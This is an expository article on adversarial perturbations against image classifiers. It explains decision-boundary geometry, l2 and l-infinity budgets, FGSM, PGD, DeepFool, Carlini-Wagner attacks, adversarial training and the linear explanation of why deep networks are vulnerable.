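# Adversarial perturbation directions and why deep neural networks are vulnerable to them

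## Adversarial perturbations as directions in input space

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen by an attacker to make the model give a wrong answer. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. A change too faint for a person to see can make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly, often with high confidence. Spammers had been evading simple text filters by adding well-chosen words since at least 2004, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first showed that modern deep networks have the same weakness. The same networks cope well with much stronger random noise, so whether a change causes an error depends on its direction as well as its size.

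### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. Many classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If we scale each number to lie between 0 and 1 (in steps of 1/255, since image files usually store 256 levels) and list them all in a fixed order, the image becomes a point in a space of $d = 150{,}528$ dimensions. Research in this field also very often uses two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10, with 32 by 32 colour images ($d = 3{,}072$), and MNIST, with 28 by 28 grey handwritten digits ($d = 784$).

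A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a point $x$ and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, $\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to one. It keeps their order, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

Training lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is small when the network gives high probability to the right class $y$. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Training adjusts the network's weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To choose that change, the attacker can use the input gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each of the $d$ input values. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and one backward pass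 through the network computes it.

The Jacobian $J$ carries more detail. It is the table of slopes of every logit, with one row per class and one column per input value, and for a small perturbation $\delta$ it predicts all the new logits at once:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta.$$

With cross-entropy loss the input gradient is just a blend of the Jacobian's rows:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\nabla f_y + \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k.$$

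Moving the input along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the correct class's logit relative to the others, with the most weight on the wrong classes that already have the highest probability. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class $k$ can use the difference of two rows of the logit Jacobian, $\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y$, which is generally a different direction.

### The decision boundary and the distance to it

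The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. The boundary distance of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation that carries it across. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took this distance as their measure of a classifier's robustness at a point, and when the boundary is flat it has a simple formula. Let $m = f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ be the lead of the right class over a rival $k$, and let $w = \nabla f_y - \nabla f_k$, which is constant in the flat case. The shortest way to the tie runs straight along $-w$, and its length is

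$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

With many classes, one does the sum for each rival and keeps the smallest answer.

If the image moves at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction, only the part of the movement along $-w$ reduces the lead, so the distance needed to cross the boundary grows to $m / (\|w\|_2 \cos\theta)$. This is twice as far at 60 degrees and 57 times as far at 89 degrees, and at 90 degrees the image never crosses. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary and still stay on the same side after a small movement in almost any direction.

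The DeepFool algorithm estimates how close an image is to a decision boundary by repeatedly applying the formula for a flat boundary to a real network, whose boundaries are curved. On two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations that averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the length of the image vector. The figures were 2 to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 20% on MNIST. The algorithm does not guarantee the shortest perturbation, so these figures are upper bounds on the true distances.

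Such nearby boundaries appear even in untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with random weights. They proved that if the depth is fixed and the network's nonlinear functions are smooth, a single gradient step of length around $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips a two-class decision with high probability for a typical input. For $d = 150{,}528$, the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.26%, which is consistent with the DeepFool measurements. However, the theorem does not specify a constant factor, so this agreement may be partly luck.

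### Measuring length

Any perturbation splits into a direction $u$ of length one and a length $\varepsilon$, so that $\delta = \varepsilon u$. "Length" needs a norm, and two are in common use:

- The l2 norm is ordinary distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

Neither norm models human eyesight. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) explain in their survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, that researchers fall back on such norms because a measure of what people can see is hard to define.

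The two norms can give very different accounts of the same change. Take a 224 by 224 colour image and alter all 150,528 values by 4/255, four steps on the 256-level scale. The l-infinity length is 4/255, or 0.016. The l2 length is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 4/255$, about 6.1. Some other changes to the same image:

| Change | l-infinity length | l2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
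| Every value by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| One value by 1, the full range | 1 | 1 |
| One value in a hundred by 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.4 |

Changing a single value from zero to its maximum is a smaller perturbation in l2 norm than a faint shift of the whole picture, but 64 times larger in l-infinity norm. In general, a perturbation's l2 norm is at least its l-infinity norm and at most $\sqrt{d}$ times that, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. It reaches the upper bound when every value changes by the same amount.

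The norm also changes which direction is best. Suppose an image has only two values, the boundary is flat with $w = (3, 4)$, and the lead is $m = 7$. The shortest perturbation by l2 is $(-0.84, -1.12)$, which runs along $-w$ and has l2 length 1.4. The shortest by l-infinity is $(-1, -1)$, which moves both values equally and has l-infinity length 1. Both reach the boundary exactly, but neither is the shortest under both norms. Likewise, in thousands of dimensions, an l2 attack on a flat boundary concentrates on the values with steep slopes, while an l-infinity attack moves every value as far as the limit allows and uses only the sign of each slope.

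That limit, called the budget and written $\varepsilon$, is the greatest length a perturbation may have. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses l-infinity budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget, because these settings are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, and Bunzel (2026) accordingly calls the l2 setting the weaker threat in *VanillaBench*.

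For a given perturbation budget, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the network to misclassify, and robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would count the correctly classified inputs for which no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, but nobody can test every perturbation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) therefore points out that a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. A fixed-direction attack computes one direction per input and then varies only the perturbation's length, while a free-direction attack may recompute the direction at every step.

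### The discovery and the first guess at a cause

Szegedy and colleagues set the problem up as a search. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, find the nearest image $x'$ that the network labels $l$, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. That is hard to solve directly. In the restatement by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the method instead minimises

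$$c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x'),$$

where the second term is small when the network assigns $x'$ to the label $l$. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If it is large, the search stays near the original image and may never reach the wrong label; if it is small, the search reaches the label but wanders further than it needs to. An outer search over $c$ looks for the value that gives the shortest successful perturbation. For the inner minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that builds up an estimate of curvature from successive gradients, in a version that respects the limits on pixel values. It worked reliably, though slowly: Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed it at more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a laptop.

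Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Much weaker adversarial perturbations reduced its accuracy to zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, later related this difference to the angle argument above. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

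More surprisingly, the perturbations transferred. A perturbation computed for one network often fooled others, including ones with a different architecture. Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused more errors in a network trained on the other half than random noise of the same strength did. The cause therefore could not be only an accident of one network's weights or training images.

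They guessed that adversarial inputs sit in rare pockets. Each pocket would be so improbable that neither the test set nor random noise would ever land in one, yet the pockets would be packed so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that nearly every image has one close by. This explains the resistance to noise, but it explains transfer much less well, since there is no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to have their pockets in the same places.

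In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) dropped the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of input space. They took an MNIST digit, varied the length of a perturbation in one adversarial direction, and plotted the logits. Past a certain length, the network misclassified the digit over a wide, unbroken range. They concluded that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact endpoint, and most later work on the causes of adversarial vulnerability starts from this conclusion.

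### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attack. At each step of adversarial training, an attack on the current model produces perturbed versions of the training images, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images under their original, correct labels. The attack has to run afresh each time, because the weak directions move as the weights do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

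$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimization trains the weights $\theta$ as usual, but on the worst case.

An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows why adversarial training needs an attack to generate its examples. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to an l-infinity norm of 0.25, their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Adversarial training cut that to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same l-infinity size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random noise almost never points in the directions that cause these errors, so the network learns almost nothing about them from it.

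Models have become more robust since then, but they still misclassify many perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists under the l-infinity budget of 8/255, the most robust reaches 75.28%. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four adversarially trained models with 71.0 to 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 42.2 to 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, at the 4/255 budget. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scores 76.5% on clean images and 0% under attack. According to Bunzel, robust ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with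 ordinary models of the same architecture.

### Four explanations

None of this says why the weak directions exist, and Salvatore and colleagues, reviewing the theories in March 2026, found no consensus. New proposals keep arriving; *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), for instance, traces vulnerability to networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions to hold them. Most of the debate, however, turns on four ideas:

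- **Linearity.** Networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large change in the logits.
- **High input dimension.** In a space with very many dimensions, almost every point of a class lies close to any region of error that is not vanishingly small, whatever classifier drew the boundary.
- **Curved boundaries shared between inputs.** The decision boundary bends towards many different images along the same few directions, so one perturbation can fool a network on most of them.
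- **Fragile features.** Networks rely on patterns that do predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse.

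## Attacks that keep one direction and attacks that recompute it

Most of the evidence about the four explanations comes from running attacks, and an attack can only find errors in the part of the input space that it searches. The simplest attacks search one straight line per image. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, described such attacks with the formula

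$$\delta = \varepsilon V,$$

where $V$ is a vector that the attack computes once for the image, usually from the input gradient. If the perturbation fails to change the class, the attacker raises $\varepsilon$ and leaves $V$ alone. Agarwal and colleagues called these attacks "fix-directional" and built a robustness score on them; "fixed-direction" means the same thing. A free-direction attack computes a new gradient as the image moves, so its path can bend.

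Every perturbation is a vector and therefore has one direction, even if a free-direction attack produced it. When the budget changes, a fixed-direction attack keeps the same direction, so its perturbations all lie on one ray from the image. A free-direction attack run separately with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 will generally return two different directions.

A fixed-direction attack differs from a universal perturbation, which is one vector for all images, because it normally computes a different $V$ for each image. It also differs from an attack confined to a subspace, which can still change direction within that subspace. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), for example, describes attacks that change only one group of input values, such as the three colour values of a single pixel. These attacks add up the absolute slopes of the loss within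 each group, pick the group with the largest sum, and move each of its values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction its slope indicates. An attacker can do this once, which gives a fixed direction, or repeat it in small steps, recomputing the slopes each time.

### The best direction under each norm

Close to an image $x$, the loss is roughly linear. With $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$ for the input gradient,

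$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker wants the largest possible $g \cdot \delta$ within the budget. To treat all the norms together, define $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which gives ordinary distance at $p = 2$ and approaches the largest single change as $p$ grows. Hölder's inequality then sets a ceiling:

$$g \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|g\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \varepsilon \|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

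Balda and colleagues give the perturbation that reaches it. Up to the sign convention, value $i$ moves by

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g_i) \, \frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{q-1}}.$$

Setting $p$ to 2 or infinity gives the two directions that most attacks use. The l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, gives a third direction as a limiting case.

| Budget measured in | Best perturbation to first order | Predicted rise in loss |
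|---|---|---|
| l2 | $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$ | $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$ |
| l-infinity | $\varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$ |
| l1 | the whole budget on the value with the steepest slope | $\varepsilon \|g\|_\infty$ |

The first two rows differ because l-infinity limits the change to each value separately, while l2 sets one limit shared by all the values. Under l1, it is most effective to put the whole change into a single value. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, ran a ten-step l1 attack of this kind on a CIFAR-10 network. It changed fewer than three of the 3,072 values per image on average, though it fooled the network on very few images.

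To first order, the most effective direction for a perturbation is the gradient $g$ under an l2 limit and $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ under an l-infinity limit. Agarwal and colleagues overlooked the role of the norm when they compared two fixed-direction attacks, one with $V = g$ and one with $V = \operatorname{sign}(g)$. The raw gradient caused more errors in every test they list. On DenseNet-161, an ImageNet classifier, the error rate at the lowest noise level was 70.6% with the raw gradient and 64.8% with its sign. They concluded that the gradient is the most effective direction and that taking the sign weakens it.

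Their formulas also multiply vectors of different lengths by the same $\varepsilon$. If no slope is exactly zero, the sign perturbation always has l-infinity length $\varepsilon$ and l2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The raw-gradient perturbation has l2 length $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, which differs from image to image and, with cross-entropy loss, shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of the right class. A higher error rate at the same $\varepsilon$ therefore does not show that one direction is better.

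The cosine of the angle between the gradient $g$ and its sign is $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2)$. If the slopes followed a bell curve, this would be about 0.80, so at equal l2 length the sign direction would raise the loss about 80% as much as the gradient direction. At equal l-infinity length on a 224 by 224 colour image, the gradient direction would raise the loss only about 27% as much as the sign direction, because its largest entry limits how far it can be scaled up. That entry, the steepest of 150,528 slopes, would be about 4.6 standard deviations from zero. Real slopes need not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

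An attempt to match budgets can still favour one attack. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) sets the l2 budget to $\sqrt{d}$ times the l-infinity budget to make the comparison fair. But an l2 ball of that size contains the whole l-infinity box, so the l2 attacker has every perturbation the l-infinity attacker has, and more. For a flat boundary with $w = (3, 4)$ and an l-infinity budget of 1, the sign perturbation lowers the lead of the correct class by 7. An l2 perturbation of length $\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 7.07, because it can move the second value by 1.13, which is more than the l-infinity budget allows.

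### Where a fixed direction fails

All of this concerns the slopes at the starting point. A small example shows what can go wrong further out. Suppose a two-class model has two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and the right class leads by

$$g(u,v) = 1 - 2u + 2u^2 - 3uv.$$

(In this example $g$ is the lead and no longer the gradient.) The input starts at $(0,0)$, where the lead is 1, and the class changes when $g$ falls below 0. The slopes are

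$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial u} = -2 + 4u - 3v, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial v} = -3u.$$

At the start they are $-2$ and $0$, so under both l2 and l-infinity the attack heads straight along $u$. With $v$ at zero, the lead on that line is

$$g(u,0) = 0.5 + 2(u - 0.5)^2,$$

which never falls below 0.5. The fixed direction fails at every length. Moving beyond $u = 0.5$ even makes things worse for the attacker, and at $u = 1$ the lead is back to 1.

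Now suppose the attack stops at $(0.5, 0)$ and recomputes the slopes. They are $0$ and $-1.5$, so the attack next moves along $v$. On this line, $g(0.5, v) = 0.5 - 1.5v$, which reaches zero at $v = 0.33$. The total perturbation is $(0.5, 0.33)$, with an l2 length of 0.60.

Because of the term $-3uv$, the input $v$ has no effect until $u$ has moved, so the gradient at the start does not include that later effect. The mistake was to choose the direction from this gradient, since a different fixed direction would have worked well. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is close to $(0.43, 0.39)$, with a length of 0.58, and an attack that happened to fix that direction would have beaten the free-direction attack by about 3%.

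Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found something similar with real networks when they used the sign of the gradient as a fixed direction. On some datasets, it failed to fool the network on some images even with a very large $\varepsilon$, so they used the smallest $\varepsilon$ that caused errors on 90% of images.

### Gradient attacks with a budget

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the standard fixed-direction attack:

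$$x' = x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by replacing the loss with its linear approximation and finding the perturbation that maximizes it within an l-infinity budget. The method needs one backward pass. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within that budget.

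Kurakin and colleagues turned this into a free-direction attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Iterated FGSM takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)).$$

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the image cannot leave the budget when $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$. With larger steps, the attack has to clip each value back into range. With the smaller step, each value moves by a total of $\varepsilon$ times the average of its $T$ signs. A value whose slope keeps the same sign throughout moves by the full $\varepsilon$, as in FGSM, so the two attacks return the same image if no slope changes sign. A value whose slope changes sign halfway ends up where it began.

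Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a random start and allows larger steps. In the l-infinity version of Mądry and colleagues, the attack works as follows:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Under l-infinity this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original; under l2 it means shortening any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. Pixel values also have to stay in their valid range.
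4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points if time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

In the two-input example, both the random start and the projection help. The slope along $v$ is zero at $(0,0)$ but already $-0.3$ at a random start of $(0.1, 0.1)$, so from there the attack moves along both inputs from the first step. Projection helps when the budget is tight. With an l2 budget of 0.59, the path through $(0.5, 0)$ reaches the limit just before the boundary. An l2 version of PGD with steps of length 0.1 reaches the edge of the budget, moves along it towards the better direction and crosses the boundary within ten steps, even from $(0,0)$.

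Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Some of the perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they pointed partly against the direction a fixed-direction attack would take. Larger perturbations also matched the starting gradient less closely. When only small perturbations were allowed, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to produce a perturbation close to PGD's, so how much an attacker loses by keeping one direction depends on how large the perturbation can be.

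PGD can still stop at a local maximum of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Gradients could still miss a rare perturbation that raises the loss much more. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

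Two variants change how the attack chooses its next step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same l1 length, and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu m_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1}).$$

With the decay $\mu$ at 0, the momentum attack is iterated FGSM. With $\mu$ at 1, every gradient on the path counts equally, so the direction turns more slowly and late gradients affect it less. Momentum was meant to help with transfer, and it keeps perturbations effective against other networks as the number of steps grows.

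The Frank-Wolfe attacks that Korotkova and Katrutsa tested don't need projection, because a mixture of two perturbations within the budget also stays within it. At each step, they compute the best first-order perturbation $s$ for the current point and mix it with the current perturbation, $\delta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\delta + \gamma s$. The usual schedule, $\gamma = 2/(k+2)$ at step $k$ counting from zero, starts with $\gamma = 1$. Under l-infinity, the first step from the original image is therefore FGSM, and later steps correct it.

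### Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. They look for a short perturbation that changes the class, and its length is part of the result.

DeepFool estimates the distance from the current point to the boundary with each rival class as $m/\|w\|_2$, treating each boundary as flat. It steps to the nearest estimated boundary, repeats the calculation from there, and stops when the predicted class changes. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% to ensure it crosses the boundary. Both the direction and the rival class can change between steps. For other norms, the method divides by $\|w\|_q$, with the same $q$ as in the derivation above. If DeepFool stops after one step, it is a fixed-direction attack. Balda and colleagues show that its perturbation then has the same direction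 as that of a budgeted attack on the same lead and differs only in length.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran FGSM on their two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. FGSM ran ten times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations averaged 3.5% and 4.7% of the length of the image vector, 13 and 25 times as long as DeepFool's. DeepFool recomputes the direction, but that explains only part of the difference in length. They measured length in l2, for which the sign of the gradient is the wrong direction. FGSM also used one $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, while DeepFool found a separate length for each image.

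The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, aims at a chosen wrong class $t$ and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

This resembles the search of Szegedy and colleagues, except that $c$ now multiplies $h$ instead of the perturbation's size. The function $h$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. Once the target's logit exceeds the others by at least $\kappa$, usually set to 0, $h$ stops falling, and the optimiser can lower the objective only by shortening the perturbation. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes the new image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(z)+1)$ and searches over $z$, which can take any value.

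In their tests, Carlini and Wagner ran Adam, an optimiser that adapts its own step sizes, for 10,000 steps at each value of $c$, and tried 20 values in a binary search for the smallest that worked. The full attack also starts from several random points near the image, because a greedy search can get stuck. Of the seven versions of $h$ they tried, the best gave perturbations about a third as long as the worst, cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had mostly used. Two attacks that both recompute the direction at every step can therefore produce perturbations of very different lengths if they use different loss functions.

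| Attack | Stays fixed for an image | Recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | direction | nothing; only the length varies |
| Iterated FGSM | budget, step size | gradient sign |
| PGD | budget, step size | gradient sign, then projection |
| Momentum | budget, step size, decay | gradient, which joins the running sum |
| DeepFool | original class | gradients, nearest rival, step length |
| Carlini-Wagner | target class, and $c$ within each run | gradient of length and logits together |

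### Why recomputing should never hurt, and why it sometimes does

Let $S$ be the set of all perturbations within the budget, $m(x')$ the lead of the right class over its strongest rival at $x'$, and $\delta_V$ the perturbation that a fixed-direction attack returns. The best free-direction attack can reach any point of $S$, and $\delta_V$ is one of them, so

$$\min_{\delta \in S} m(x+\delta) \;\le\; m(x+\delta_V).$$

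If the right-hand side is below zero, the left-hand side is too, so whenever a fixed direction succeeds, the best free-direction attack also succeeds. But the inequality compares a fixed direction with a perfect search of $S$, which none of the attacks above guarantees.

The easiest way to make an iterative attack look weaker than a one-step attack is to take steps that are too short. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects phishing links. They scored each attack by the network's accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The one-step attack, FGSM, scored 0.610, and PGD scored 0.725. But their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a value by at most 0.10. At budgets above 0.10, which make up two-thirds of the range, FGSM used a larger perturbation than PGD could reach.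 Rajhans and Khawarev varied the step size and traced the anomaly to it.

A random start can make the same problem harder to spot. The settings in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) include a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 and five steps of 2/255, which add up to 0.039. A uniform random start moves each value by 0.05 on average, so much of the final perturbation is noise. Steps that are too large can instead make the image jump back and forth between opposite sides of the allowed box.

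More steps also don't help if the gradient contains no information. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a model that adds up many decision trees, with ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing each input slightly and measuring the change in output. A decision tree's output is constant almost everywhere, so most of the estimates were near zero and the attack direction was close to random. The phishing score was 0.920 whether the attack re-estimated the gradient for 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps. A random search that doesn't use gradients lowered the score to 0.362.

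An attacker can guard against all of these failures with little extra computation by also running FGSM and keeping whichever perturbation lowers the lead more. The combined attack never does worse than FGSM at the same budget.

That guarantee requires both attacks to use the same norm. Korotkova and Katrutsa report FGSM and PGD results for a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, but FGSM can change each of the 3,072 values by 8/255, while PGD is limited to 8/255 for the sum of all the changes. The network's accuracy is 50.7% under FGSM and 94.2% under ten steps of PGD. They include FGSM only as a reference point, and we can't tell from these two numbers whether recomputing the direction helps.

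The inequality also requires that the attacks be tested on the same model used to compute the perturbations. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) uses perturbations computed on a neural network to attack a different malware detector, a random forest. FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at every budget, and its best rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD. PGD's perturbations were also 21% smaller on average, which may explain some of the difference. But even at equal length the inequality would not apply, because PGD searches for weak points in the neural network that the random forest may not share.

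## The linear explanation of vulnerability

The linear explanation starts with the simplest kind of classifier. Suppose a two-class model gives each image the score $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with one weight per input value, and picks the class by the sign of the score. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The best l-infinity perturbation moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of its weight, which changes the score by

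$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, d\, \bar{w},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each value doesn't depend on how many values the image has, but the change in the score grows in proportion to their number. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only about $\varepsilon \bar{w} \sqrt{d}$. With every weight of size 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, the changes are:

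| Image | Values | Signs matched to the weights | Random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.031 | 0.0011 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.0022 | 55 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 388 |

The ratio is $\sqrt{d}$. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, lowering the score by 5.9 takes the model from 99.7% confidence to even odds. A random perturbation of the same size has almost no effect.

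A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the image is far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. They also argued that a classifier should not respond to pixel changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because image files discard such differences anyway. However, many of these changes together can strongly affect a linear classifier's output, even if each has little effect alone.

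Designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The common ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even networks of S-shaped sigmoid units usually work best when most units stay in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that deep networks are too linear to resist the perturbations that fool a linear model. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

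### One-step attacks on different models

If a network is close to linear, an attacker should need only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method on several kinds of model:

| Model | Dataset | Budget | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear scores) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
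| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

They also trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

The maxout results support the linear view, since an attack designed for linear models fooled deep ones on most images. But the MNIST budget is about 64 times the 1/255 used in the precision argument. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the larger budget by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable. They showed one example of a change near the limit of image precision, a photograph that GoogLeNet misclassified after a single step of 0.007.

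Goodfellow and colleagues used an RBF network as their nonlinear comparison. An RBF unit responds strongly only near one point in input space. The network still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits, but its confidence in those errors averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. The researchers called RBF networks resistant in this sense. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version with enough of this nonlinearity to resist the attack had a high training error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can be both accurate and protected by nonlinearity. The researchers took the training difficulty as a sign that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

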